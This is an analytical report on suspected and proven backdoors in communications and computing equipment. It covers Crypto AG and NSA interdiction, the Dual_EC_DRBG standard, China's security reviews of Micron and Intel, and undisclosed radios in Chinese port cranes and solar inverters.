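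The case also shows that a buyer can make the right decision on suspicion alone. As far as anyone knows, Beijing had not found a rigged machine in 1975. It had reason to think that a supplier friendly to Washington might be helping Washington, and it was right, but the same reasoning would have led it to reject an honest Swiss company too.

Other countries could also use the weakness once it existed. According to GPDel, Swiss intelligence learned in 1993 who owned the company and began collecting technical details so that it too could decrypt messages from the weak machines. It later did this with American consent. A member of GPDel told Swissinfo that Switzerland benefited especially when Libya was holding Swiss hostages.

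### How the company handled suspicion

Most of Crypto's employees did not know who owned it, but some of its engineers came close to finding out. In 1977 the company dismissed one of them, Peter Frutiger, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages. He had apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it would be unable to read messages encrypted with it. The company had built fifty machines with the algorithm before managers noticed. They sold those machines to banks and put the weak version back into the rest.

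After the Falklands War, Argentina concluded that its Crypto equipment had exposed its communications. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and said that the NSA had probably broken an old speech scrambler, but that the main Crypto product remained unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Buehler, and held him for nine months until the company paid $1 million, which the BND secretly supplied. Buehler had not known that the equipment was rigged. When he told the Swiss press about his suspicions, Crypto's chief executive went on television and denied allegations that he knew to be true. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran soon resumed buying.

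Swiss investigators had a chance to settle the matter much earlier. In 1977 a former head of research at Crypto, almost certainly Frutiger, told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it weaken machines for export. The army's signals office did not obtain a suitable machine until 1982, from a neighbouring country. Its tests found a discrepancy between the machine's circuits and the user manual, but the office could neither prove nor rule out manipulation, even with an insider's account and the device itself. The cipher machine was far simpler than a modern processor.

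The police investigated again in 1994, questioning Buehler and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two could describe any manipulation, and the police could trace the company's ownership no further than a foundation in Liechtenstein. Swiss intelligence told the police that it had no sign of foreign agencies behind the company, although it already knew of their involvement.

The Swiss government's own Crypto AG machines were secure. GPDel attributes this partly to the government's ability to test them and influence their design, and concludes that the government should buy encryption only from domestic suppliers that are demonstrably Swiss-owned. This is sensible advice for a state with its own codebreakers, but domestic production does not guarantee security. Crypto AG was itself a Swiss manufacturer, and the delegation found that another had sold insecure devices to the Swiss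 government and two large companies.

### How the NSA altered equipment in transit

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents. One of them, NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), is an internal article by a manager whose unit arranged access to difficult targets. It describes interdiction, in which NSA staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to a target and took them to a secret location. There the agency's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, installed a "beacon", an implant that would later contact the NSA over the internet. Staff then repacked the equipment and sent it on to the buyer.

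The manager called such operations some of the unit's most productive and described a beacon that made contact after several months and let the NSA explore the surrounding network. In January 2015 *Der Spiegel* published a fuller version, which identified the buyer as Syria's state telecoms company. A photograph with the article shows employees opening a box with the logo of Cisco, the American network equipment maker, as Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA* pointed out.

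In its May 2014 notice *Customer Recommendations*, Cisco said that it does not work with any government "to weaken or compromise our products". It noted that the published text identified no specific Cisco product, explained no technique and revealed no new vulnerability. Cisco could therefore give customers only general advice, such as watching their networks for unusual traffic. Its chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama, and the company later began sending some equipment to decoy addresses, according to Schneier (2015), in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*. A false address makes the right parcel harder to identify, but would help little if the NSA could read the order itself.

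An NSA catalogue from 2008 and 2009 lists tools that the agency's staff could install. *Shopping for Spy Gear* (Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, 2014) described it in *Der Spiegel*, which published 49 of its pages. The tools included implants that survived when the owner reinstalled a device's software, and USB plugs with hidden radios. DEITYBOUNCE hid in the start-up firmware of Dell servers, and other tools targeted equipment from Cisco, Juniper, Hewlett-Packard and Huawei. SecurityWeek's *NSA Document Lists Tools Targeting Popular Hardware, Software* noted that the *Spiegel* article did not allege that these companies had helped the NSA.

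The catalogue lists the tools the agency offered its operators, but not whose devices the operators altered. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that included code for a Cisco firewall implant listed in the catalogue. Cisco analysed the code and confirmed that one of the accompanying tools exploited a flaw the company had not known about. The leak and Cisco's analysis were strong evidence that at least some of the tools in the catalogue had been built.

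### Shotgiant, the operation against Huawei

While American officials were warning about Huawei, the NSA was breaking into the company's network. The operation, called Shotgiant, began in 2007, and by 2010 the agency had access to servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, according to *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (Sanger and Perlroth, 2014). The agency collected a large share of the staff's email from January 2009 on, including messages from the founder, Ren Zhengfei. It also obtained source code for Huawei products, according to *Targeting Huawei*, Transcend Media Service's reprint of *Der Spiegel*'s report.

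The NSA's stated aims, set out in a set of its slides, were to find out whether Huawei was gathering intelligence for China and to use Huawei's presence abroad to enter other networks, with Iran, Afghanistan, Pakistan, Kenya and Cuba as priorities. According to the speaker's notes, many of the agency's targets used Huawei products, and "we want to make sure that we know how to exploit these products". The notes also mention a fear that China could use Huawei's equipment to spy or to shut down services. American officials thus believed their own warnings about Huawei's equipment while trying to exploit it themselves.

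Huawei's spokesman William Plummer said that the NSA was doing to Huawei what Americans had always accused China of doing through it. He added that if the agency had read the company's files, it must know that Huawei was independent and should say so. This is a reasonable challenge, but the published documents do not resolve it. The NSA might have found nothing, or it might have found something it could not reveal without exposing its methods. NSA analysts also worried that they were missing many of Ren's messages.

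### Dual_EC_DRBG, a weakness in a standard

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved four methods for generating such numbers, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the NSA. Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a whole number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible.

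At each step the generator multiplies Q by a secret internal number, s, and releases all but 16 binary digits of the result as its random output. It also multiplies P by s to get its next internal number. Suppose whoever chose the two points kept a secret number e for which P = eQ. That person can take one block of output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing digits and recover sQ. Multiplying sQ by e gives e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP, and therefore the generator's next internal number. From then on, they can predict everything the generator produces, including the keys.

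Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. They did not claim that anyone had kept such a number, and outsiders have no way to check. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that Snowden's documents described an NSA effort to weaken encryption standards, including this one. NIST then advised against using the generator. That December, Reuters reported that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. NIST began withdrawing the generator in April 2014. The case for a deliberate backdoor is strong but circumstantial, because nobody has published the secret number.

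Juniper, an American firewall maker, used the generator with its own value of Q. In 2012 an intruder replaced that value in Juniper's software, which allowed someone else to decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper did not discover the change until December 2015. Bloomberg later reported that people involved in the investigation blamed a Chinese hacking group. If they were right, China took over a weakness that American intelligence had probably created.

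### Three routes, and what a vendor's denial settles

American intelligence used three ways to get into other people's equipment, and the manufacturer's role was different in each. Crypto AG's managers knew about the backdoor and helped to build it. Interdiction bypasses the vendor, so a customer can receive an altered router even though Cisco shipped a clean one. With a compromised standard, engineers who may be entirely innocent build the weakness into their own product by following the standard correctly.

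A vendor's honest denial that it built a backdoor rules out only its own complicity. Cisco's statement and the NSA's account of intercepting equipment can therefore both be true, and Nvidia's denial about the H20 has the same limit. The person making the denial must also be in a position to know whether a backdoor exists. Buehler could have sworn in good faith that the machines he sold were sound, while his chief executive lied about them despite knowing the truth.

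Different precautions work against each route. A buyer worried about interdiction can collect equipment in person or compare it with units bought elsewhere under another name. Neither precaution helps against a complicit vendor, whose products may all contain the same flaw. Published standards are easier to examine, and outside researchers found the problem in Dual_EC_DRBG within about a year. But the generator stayed in the standard for years after that, so the discovery alone did not protect its users.

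### How China uses this record

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokespeople have repeatedly raised Crypto AG and the Snowden documents when asked about Huawei. In October 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center cited the NSA's interception of equipment in a report that claimed the United States had invented Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that Washington attributes to China. These references accurately describe what the United States did, but they do not show that an ordinary American company has built a backdoor for the government. The CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, and the NSA intercepted Cisco's equipment without the company's knowledge.

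In April 2025, police in the Chinese city of Harbin put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list over cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. According to the state news agency Xinhua, the NSA had also sent encrypted data to Windows computers in Heilongjiang province, apparently to activate backdoors already in Windows. The police published neither the data nor the location of a backdoor, so outsiders could not test the claim.

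That August, the Cyber Security Association of China said American intelligence had used a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email software to spy on a Chinese defence company for nearly a year. If so, American intelligence exploited a vulnerability, and the association did not show that Microsoft had intended the flaw.

The most detailed case followed in October 2025, when the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps China's standard time. The ministry said the intrusion began in March 2022 through a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service, and that the attackers later used 42 hacking tools. China's national computer emergency team published a technical report with dates, network addresses and descriptions of the malware. The team linked one tool to the NSA because the tool resembled DanderSpritz, an NSA program that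 the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. The resemblance supports the accusation, but by 2022 any capable group could have studied or copied DanderSpritz. The report also does not show that the phone's maker took part.

### The American reply

The US embassy in Beijing did not answer the October accusations directly and called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks. American officials had given a fuller defence after the Snowden disclosures, saying that the NSA broke into foreign networks only for national security, whereas China stole from companies to help its own businesses. A White House spokeswoman told Sanger and Perlroth that the United States does not give the intelligence it collects to American companies to make them more competitive. American officials also distinguish spying on chosen targets from compromising networks on a large scale, which they accuse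 Chinese hackers of doing.

The point about commercial theft holds up fairly well, since the published Shotgiant documents do not show the NSA passing Huawei's source code to Cisco or any other competitor. The claim to be selective also fits interdiction, which involved particular parcels for particular buyers, but it fits the other operations badly. BND officials complained that the Americans wanted to sell rigged Crypto machines to almost anyone, including allies, and a weak encryption standard endangers everyone who uses it. In December 2013 Obama's review panel urged the government not to undermine encryption standards. Shotgiant also went beyond surveillance, with plans to use Huawei's equipment for offensive operations if the president ordered them.

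The American defence concerns whom the United States spies on and why, so it offers little reassurance to a buyer that is a legitimate target by that standard. A Chinese data centre that trains advanced AI, possibly with military uses, would be an obvious target.

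## China's reviews of Micron, Intel and other American suppliers

Chinese officials keep American equipment out of sensitive systems in two main ways. The CAC can hold a formal cybersecurity review and announce the result, as it did with the memory-chip maker Micron in 2023. Officials can also give government offices and state companies lists of approved products, or tell them to replace foreign ones, often without publishing anything. Beijing describes these measures as security precautions, while American officials and many analysts see them as retaliation for US export controls or help for Chinese manufacturers. The timing and scope of each measure provide some evidence of its motive.

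### How a cybersecurity review works

The CAC announced the cybersecurity review system on 22 May 2014, three days after American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. Its stated aim was to stop suppliers from illegally controlling, disrupting or shutting down their customers' systems, according to the legal scholar Ma in *国家网络安全审查制度的保障功能及其实现路径*. Laws passed in 2015 and 2016 gave the reviews a legal basis. The current rules took effect in February 2022, and Creemers and Webster translated them into English as *Cybersecurity Review Measures (Revised)* (2022).

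A review normally starts with the buyer. An operator of critical information infrastructure must consider whether a product could affect national security and, if so, report the purchase to the Cybersecurity Review Office, part of the CAC. The operator submits a written declaration, a risk analysis and the contract. The supplier must cooperate and provide any further material the office requests. The rules are broad enough for the office to ask for source code and chip designs, though they mention neither.

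The supplier must also promise not to use its products to take data or control equipment illegally, and not to cut off supplies or support "without reasonable grounds". An American company can hardly be sure of keeping the second promise, because the US government could order it to cut them off.

The government can also start a review itself. Article 16 appears to provide for this, although DigiChina (2023), a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, found no explicit provision. Under the article, any of the 13 agencies in the system can propose a review, which then needs approval from a Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping. The lawyers Duan, Cai and Hu (2022), in *快评新《网络安全审查办法》*, also concluded that regulators can act on their own authority. The CAC had done so in 2021, when it opened its first publicized review, of the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi, two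 days after Didi listed in New York. Didi later paid a fine of about $1.2 billion.

Reviewers consider whether someone could use a product to steal data or sabotage a network. They also consider whether the supplier obeys Chinese law and whether politics or trade disputes could interrupt deliveries, so a product can fail even if it has no flaws.

The office has 30 working days for a preliminary review, or 45 in complex cases, and the other agencies then have 15 working days to comment. If they disagree, a longer procedure begins. The office must give the party under review the result in writing, but the rules do not require it to publish its reasons. A supplier that thinks the reviewers are unfair can complain to the same office or to another "relevant department", but the rules do not mention appeals to a court.

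Article 67 of the *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), as translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, penalises the buyer. An operator in a critical sector that uses a product that failed a required review, or never underwent one, must stop using it and pay a fine of one to ten times the purchase price. Other customers may keep buying the product. The law names telecoms, energy, transport, water, finance, public services and online government as critical sectors, but Beijing has not specified exactly which companies are covered.

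### The Micron review

The CAC announced its review of Micron on 31 March 2023 in a one-sentence notice. The notice cites the relevant laws and mentions supply-chain security and "product issues and hidden dangers", in DigiChina's translation, but identifies no suspected fault. The review covered everything Micron sold in China, although DigiChina observed that the system had seemed designed to assess one product in one use. Under that approach, a device acceptable in a factory might still be unsuitable for the power grid.

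On 21 May the CAC announced that Micron's products had failed and that operators of critical infrastructure should stop buying them. Reuters' *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases* reported that the CAC had found "serious network security risks" that endangered the infrastructure supply chain. *China warns against Micron's cybersecurity risks* (Yang 2023), in the state newspaper China Daily, used the phrase "serious hidden problems". The Chinese term, *yinhuan*, is the ordinary word for a latent hazard, such as bad wiring, and does not imply that anyone hid anything. The CAC did not say what the risks were or which products had them.

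It is hard to guess what the reviewers could have found. Micron makes DRAM, which holds data while a computer is working, and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. A plain memory chip would make a poor spying device because it has no internet connection and mostly carries out the processor's commands. A solid-state drive would be better suited to spying because it contains a small processor with its own firmware. In 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky described hacking tools, widely attributed to the NSA, that could rewrite the firmware of drives from more than a dozen brands. Reuters listed Micron, Samsung and Western Digital among them. Micron said it had not known about the tools. The CAC didn't mention this research, which would have given it equal reason to review Samsung.

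The finding may have been about supply instead. Hong Yanqing, a Beijing law professor quoted by DigiChina, linked the review to the disruption that changing American export rules had caused in the chip trade. Washington had put Micron's Chinese competitor YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022, and Chinese officials could reasonably fear that Washington would one day cut off American memory chips too. That would be a real security concern, but it has nothing to do with backdoors. The CAC identified no flaw, so its announcement is not evidence of even an accidental vulnerability.

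Micron defended the security of its products during the review, but afterwards said only that it looked forward to further discussions with the Chinese authorities. The US Commerce Department said China's claims had "no basis in fact" (Axios, *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk*, 2023). A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman replied that the reviews do "not target specific countries or regions" (Fortune, 2023).

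The timing of China's review of Micron makes it hard to believe that the regulator was concerned only with faulty memory chips. On the day the review began, Japan announced controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, following similar moves by the United States and the Netherlands. China announced the result during a summit in Japan of the G7 group of rich democracies, whose leaders were agreeing on a response to economic "coercion". A few days earlier, Micron had said it would invest up to 500 billion yen ($3.7 billion) in Japan. The timing does not prove retaliation, and seven weeks is a plausible length for an ordinary review.

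China could also act against Micron with little harm to itself, because Chinese buyers could get similar chips from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. This fits well with retaliation as a motive, though a cautious government might also start with the products that are easiest to replace. The availability of Korean chips is weaker evidence of industrial policy, since much of the business was likely to go to Korean companies rather than Chinese ones.

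### What the ban cost Micron

Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expected little damage to Micron, because most of its Chinese customers made phones and computers rather than running infrastructure. Micron's finance chief, Mark Murphy, at first estimated that a low to high single-digit percentage of the company's revenue was at risk, according to AnandTech's *Micron Expects Impact as China Bans Its Products from 'Critical' Industries*.

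Less than a month later, Micron raised the estimate. Companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong accounted for about a quarter of its revenue, and it now considered half of that at risk, according to Micron's *Form 8-K* (2023), a filing for investors. Infrastructure operators and government representatives had been contacting Micron's customers, including phone makers, about their future use of its chips. The ban did not apply to phone makers, but those hoping to sell phones to a state bank have good reason to check what the bank will accept.

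By October 2025 Micron had decided to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China, according to two people quoted in *Micron to exit server chips business in China after ban* (2025), a Reuters story published by The Express Tribune. It planned to keep selling to Chinese car and phone makers, and to two customers with large data centres outside China, including Lenovo. Micron confirmed that the ban had hurt its data-centre business. The company had missed a boom in data-centre construction that increased sales for Samsung, SK Hynix and the Chinese memory makers YMTC and CXMT.

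Liu (2026), in *Micron posts record revenue on AI surge*, reported that the two Chinese companies have continued to take market share in DRAM and NAND, though foreign companies still dominate the high-bandwidth memory used with AI processors. Micron can afford the loss because demand for memory is so strong elsewhere. It has not left China altogether, and in November 2026 Duprey (2026), in *Micron Has $14.6 Billion in China-Linked Revenue*, asked how far new US export rules threatened that revenue.

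### The call for a review of Intel

On 16 October 2024 the Cyber Security Association of China asked for a review of Intel, which makes the main processors in most of the country's computers. The association is an industry group with close ties to the state, according to CNN (2024). Its request did not oblige the CAC to act. The Shanghai news site Kankanews published the Chinese text of the request.

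Much of the text is accurate. It describes Downfall, a flaw disclosed in 2023 that could expose passwords and encryption keys left in a processor's internal storage, and several similar flaws that researchers found later. The association also complains about crashes in recent desktop processors, which Intel traced partly to its own faulty code. It found a web server program from 2014 in firmware released in December 2022 for an Intel server board. Like the old software that British inspectors found in Huawei's base stations, this is little evidence of intent.

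The backdoor accusation concerns Intel's Management Engine, a small separate computer inside the chipset, the chip that connects the main processor to other parts of the machine. It has its own operating system and starts before the main processor. It can reach almost all the data on the computer, according to *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, a study by the Russian security company Positive Technologies. The owner can't remove it completely, because the computer can't start without it. It runs only software that Intel has signed, as the digital-rights group EFF pointed out, so the owner can't replace that software with their own version.

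On many business computers, the Management Engine also runs Active Management Technology, which lets a company's technicians repair machines remotely even if Windows will not start. In 2017 researchers found a serious flaw in its login check. The software compared only as many characters as the user had sent with the correct answer, so anyone who sent an empty answer got in. This could easily have been an honest mistake. The flaw affected computers on which someone had activated the feature, and Intel issued a fix.

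The hidden switch that the association linked to the NSA does exist. The Positive Technologies researchers found an undocumented setting labelled "High Assurance Platform", the name of an NSA programme for secure computers. When they turned it on, the Management Engine prepared the hardware and then stopped before starting its main functions. Intel told them it had added the setting, which it did not officially support, at the request of computer makers whose customer was evaluating the programme. The US government later imposed sanctions on Positive Technologies for allegedly helping Russian intelligence, but Intel's reply confirms the researchers' central finding.

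The switch is an undocumented function found by inspection, the second-highest grade, but it closes a way into the computer instead of opening one. The association argued that the NSA could protect its own machines while everyone else's stayed exposed. The agency would have had equal reason to want the switch if it knew of a backdoor in the Management Engine or if it simply disliked having a powerful, closed component that might contain mistakes. The login flaw shows that worrying about mistakes was justified.

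Whether the Management Engine itself is a backdoor depends partly on the definition. TechRepublic called it one because it can bypass a computer's normal security. But Intel openly sells it as a management tool, so it is not a hidden way in. The more serious problem is that Intel, like the maker of a home router, controls the updates. An Intel executive had earlier written that the company "does not put back doors in its products". In its reply to the association, Intel promised only to clarify any concerns and reaffirmed its commitment to "product safety and quality".

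The association also raised political grievances that have no bearing on processor security, complaining that Intel had received American subsidies, told suppliers to avoid goods from Xinjiang, listed Taiwan alongside China in financial reports and stopped supplying Huawei and ZTE. Trivium China's *Cybersecurity Association of China calls for cybersecurity review into Intel* (2024) described such reviews as a means of political pressure that the CAC had already used against Didi and Micron. Investors evidently expected Chinese competitors to benefit, as shares in the processor maker Loongson rose 9.1 per cent, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Stocks Jump as Intel Comes Under Fire for Security Weaknesses*.

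A year later regulators had still taken no action against Intel. Its Management Engine could do far more harm than a memory chip, so regulators should have started with Intel if they were ranking suppliers by technical risk. But by the association's figures, Intel had about 91 per cent of China's market for x86 servers, the most common kind, in 2022. Replacing Intel's chips would have taken Chinese data centres years, compared with months for Micron's, and this seems to explain the difference between the two cases better than technical risk does.

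### Approved lists and orders to replace foreign products

China excludes foreign suppliers mostly through purchasing rules, which require no finding against a particular company. In February 2015 Reuters compared several years of the list from which China's central government buys equipment. Cisco had 60 products on the list in 2012 and none by late 2014. The number of approved foreign technology brands had fallen by a third, while thousands of products, mostly from Chinese companies, were added. Snowden's disclosures in 2013 gave Beijing a strong security reason to drop Cisco, whose equipment the NSA had intercepted, but they don't explain why so many other foreign brands disappeared.

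The *Financial Times* reported in December 2019 that the Communist Party had told government offices to replace foreign computers and software within three years, with 30 per cent to be replaced in 2020, 50 per cent in 2021 and the rest in 2022. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, a September 2022 directive called Document 79 told state companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027. Officials considered it so sensitive that they let executives read it but not copy it.

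In December 2023 a state testing centre published its first list of "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems. All 18 processors came from Chinese companies, and procurement rules directed government agencies to require products of this kind. One of the approved companies, Hygon, developed its processors from a design licensed from AMD, Intel's American competitor. Hygon's inclusion suggests that officials cared more about having a Chinese company control production and future updates than about keeping American circuit designs out of government computers.

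Retaliation alone does not explain these measures well. They run for years and apply to foreign companies in general, and one of them, Document 79, came a month before the American chip controls of October 2022. After ZTE's shutdown in 2018, Beijing had a security reason to depend less on American suppliers even if it had never worried about backdoors. The same policy also guarantees sales to Chinese manufacturers, and the published rules do not show which aim mattered more.

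The case for precaution is stronger with security software, which can often read most files on a computer and regularly contacts its maker for updates. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In January 2026 Reuters reported, citing people briefed on the matter, that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using products from more than a dozen American and Israeli suppliers, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point. The authorities feared that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad.

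The timing offers little evidence that China was retaliating, since the two governments were then preparing for President Trump's visit to Beijing. CrowdStrike was reportedly on the list even though it said it did not sell in China, which suggests that officials chose companies by nationality rather than by checking what Chinese firms had installed.

The US government had used much the same reasoning in June 2024, when it banned Kaspersky's antivirus software mainly because the Russian government could give the company orders. Neither the United States nor China requires proof of a backdoor before it excludes a supplier. The US government published its reasons for excluding Kaspersky and Huawei, and Huawei could challenge them in court, whereas the CAC has never publicly explained what was wrong with Micron's chips.

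## Undisclosed radios in Chinese cranes, inverters and buses

In several disputes over Chinese equipment, inspectors have identified a specific part, such as a cellular modem on a port crane or a SIM card in a bus, which the CAC did not do with Micron. Finding such a part doesn't explain why someone put it there, and the public evidence varies considerably between cases. The US Coast Guard published photographs of a modem and its antenna, while the best-known report about solar equipment relies on two unnamed people.

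### Cellular modems on port cranes

Shanghai Zhenhua Heavy Industries (ZPMC), a Chinese state-owned company, made about 80 per cent of the ship-to-shore cranes that lift containers on and off ships in American ports, according to U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command's *2025 CTIME Chinese Cranes Special Edition* (2025). In early 2024 the Coast Guard knew of more than 200 Chinese-made cranes at American ports and related sites and had assessed about half of them for cyber threats, according to Nextgov's *Chinese-made cargo equipment enables cyber, espionage risks in US ports* (2024).

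During one of these inspections, a Coast Guard team found a cellular modem on a crane's spreader, the part that grips the container. The modem was not on the electrical schematics. House committees investigating ZPMC made the discovery public in March 2024 and said that the ports' contracts did not include such devices and that port officials could not explain them. WorldCargo News' *ZPMC denies cybersecurity threats to U.S. ports* (2024) reported that the committees also described a modem in another port's server room, next to the cranes' firewall, and said that some modems had active connections to the cranes' working parts.

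The modems on the spreaders were connected to a small computer that controlled everything on them. Anyone who got in through a modem could have stopped the spreader and probably overridden the operator in the cabin, without passing through the port's firewall or monitoring systems. U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command found that the modems played no part in normal operation, and they have since been removed. The teams found other modems in the cranes' lifts, which call for help if someone gets stuck and did not appear to have any digital link to the rest of the crane.

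Ports and technicians have ordinary reasons to want remote access to a crane. Its main computers sit at the top of a structure as tall as a 20-storey building, and the lift is slow and often busy. The Coast Guard found that technicians commonly set up their own remote connections to avoid the climb, and that ports often asked vendors to fix computer problems remotely. Its report lists the spreader modems under "unexpected services", meaning upgrades that the contract did not include or that the owner had not noticed. Remote maintenance could explain why a manufacturer would fit a modem, but not why it left the modem off the schematics.

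ZPMC replied on 10 March 2024 that its cranes posed no cybersecurity risk to any port and that the reports could mislead people who had not checked the facts (Lin, 2024, *ZPMC-made cranes pose no cybersecurity threat, says company*). Beijing had already called American worries about the cranes "entirely paranoia". The American Association of Port Authorities also objected to the coverage (The Maritime Executive, 2024, *Ports Provide Context Refuting Overblown Reports of "Chinese Spy Cranes"*). The association cited sworn testimony by Rear Admiral John Vann, head of Coast Guard Cyber Command, that there had been no known security breaches involving port equipment. Vann had also said that his teams had found no malware. The association's members had an interest in defending the cranes, since they own them and Chinese cranes cost about half as much as competitors'.

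Vann's testimony is less reassuring than it sounds. By 2025 the Coast Guard had carried out 11 missions and spent hundreds of days monitoring cranes without seeing malicious activity, but most of the missions were meant to find weaknesses rather than intruders. The Coast Guard also expects a capable attacker to use the crane's own functions, which would look like normal work, and many ports kept too few records to tell the difference.

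The teams mostly found ordinary neglect by the ports and their suppliers. Some cranes ran Windows XP or Windows 7, old versions that criminals could exploit without help from ZPMC. Many accounts had shared or easily guessed passwords, and crane networks were poorly separated from other systems. The US Maritime Administration (MARAD, 2024) wrote that the risks from foreign cranes did not substantially outweigh those from other industrial equipment in ports.

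The committees' final report, in September 2024, added that ZPMC had pressed American ports to allow it remote access. ZPMC may have simply wanted to sell maintenance, since a company that already had secret access to the cranes would have had less need to ask for it openly. But the requests also show that ZPMC wanted a lasting connection, and Beijing could order the state-owned company to use it.

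The report also makes it harder to say who was responsible for the equipment. ZPMC's engineers in China had installed control technology from the Swiss company ABB on cranes bound for the United States, and the committees said this created a security weakness. ABB told the committees it did not share software or code with China. They doubted this because they believed Chinese law requires companies to hand over source code, although the published rules for China's cybersecurity reviews do not mention such a requirement.

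The spreader modem is an undocumented component found by inspection, which is the second-highest grade of evidence. The Coast Guard's report omits who paid for the modem's mobile service and what data passed through it. Those two facts would be the best evidence of whether the modem was a forgotten maintenance device or a spying tool, and a mobile operator would normally have records of both.

### Radios in solar inverters and batteries

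An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that a grid uses. Most modern inverters connect to the internet so that the manufacturer can update and repair them. Electricity companies usually install firewalls to block direct communication with China, but a hidden radio would bypass them.

Reuters, citing two sources, reported in May 2025 that American experts who take apart grid equipment had found such devices in some Chinese inverters. One source said experts had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. Neither source would name a manufacturer or say how many devices had been found. Reuters could not establish how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined, so there is no way to tell what share contained the devices.

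The US Department of Energy neither confirmed nor denied the discoveries. A spokesperson said that manufacturers often failed to document what their products could do, and that "this functionality may not have malicious intent". The Chinese embassy in Washington objected that the United States was stretching the idea of national security to smear China's achievements. The report did not name the manufacturers it accused, so none could give a specific answer.

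The trade publication pv magazine (2025) said it could not verify the claims. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more details and named sources. The claims gained some support in September 2025, when Reuters described a written warning from the Federal Highway Administration about undocumented cellular radios in certain foreign-made inverters and battery systems, which often power roadside signs and cameras. A government document is stronger evidence than the word of two anonymous officials, but this one did not name the products either, so engineers elsewhere could not buy the same model and inspect it.

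An unlisted radio can end up in an inverter for harmless reasons. For example, a factory may use one circuit board for several markets and leave a cellular module on it even where the customer did not order one. Nothing published so far shows whether that happened here.

### The inverters that stopped working in November 2024

Six months before the Reuters story, some American homeowners found that their inverters, made by the Chinese company Deye, had shut down. Their screens displayed a message that the devices were not permitted in Pakistan, the United States or the United Kingdom, according to BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*. Deye also supplies hardware and software to the American brand Sol-Ark. BornCity first reported that Sol-Ark had switched the inverters off, then published a correction from its source, who said that Sol-Ark-branded inverters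 had kept working.

The cause seems to have been a quarrel over sales territory. According to a consumer-rights wiki run by the Rossmann Group, Deye had an exclusive agreement with an American distributor and believed that traders had imported the disabled units unofficially. EG4 Electronics (2024), which competes with Sol-Ark, said in a joint statement with its Chinese partner Luxpowertek that system messages had referred to exclusivity agreements. EG4 and Luxpowertek both stood to gain customers from the affair, but their statement fits the other accounts.

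*Photovoltaics*, an article on the German technology site heise online, reports that Deye told the site only "a few inverters" had shown a pop-up message and that the company had not remotely controlled or affected any of them. Reuters later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that someone had disabled the inverters from China. Both accounts could be partly true if Deye had written a regional lock into the firmware in advance, so that each inverter shut itself down without receiving a command that day.

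If Deye did send a command, the inverters contained a kill switch that their owners had not known about. That would make it a backdoor under the definition used here, even though the purpose was to protect a sales contract. The incident also shows more than the reports of hidden radios about what a manufacturer's software can do, even without government involvement, because equipment in people's homes stopped working.

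### Why many small inverters matter to a grid

A grid has to supply almost exactly as much power as its users consume at every moment. If supply suddenly drops, the remaining generators slow slightly and the grid's frequency falls below its normal level, which is 50 cycles per second in Europe. Power stations and batteries held in reserve then make up the difference. Operators of the continental European grid keep enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts (GW), roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. If the frequency still falls to 49 cycles per second, automatic switches start cutting off customers to save the rest of the grid.

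If 600,000 home inverters, each supplying 5 kilowatts on a sunny afternoon, stopped in the same second, the grid would lose 3 GW. Replacing that power would use up the entire fast reserve, and any further fault would then be hard to absorb. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, whose members compete with Chinese companies, estimates that Chinese-made inverters are linked to more than 200 GW of European solar capacity. An attacker would need to control only about 1.5 per cent of that capacity to cause a 3 GW loss.

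The real number would depend on the weather and the time of day. If the inverters were running at half power, the attacker would need 1.2 million of them, and at night switching off solar panels would achieve nothing. Experts also disagree about how much power an attacker would need to control. Those Reuters consulted thought that control of 3 to 4 GW could cause widespread disruption in Europe, while DW quoted an estimate of roughly 10 GW, which would take 2 million inverters in the same example. DW also noted that nobody is known to have used Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

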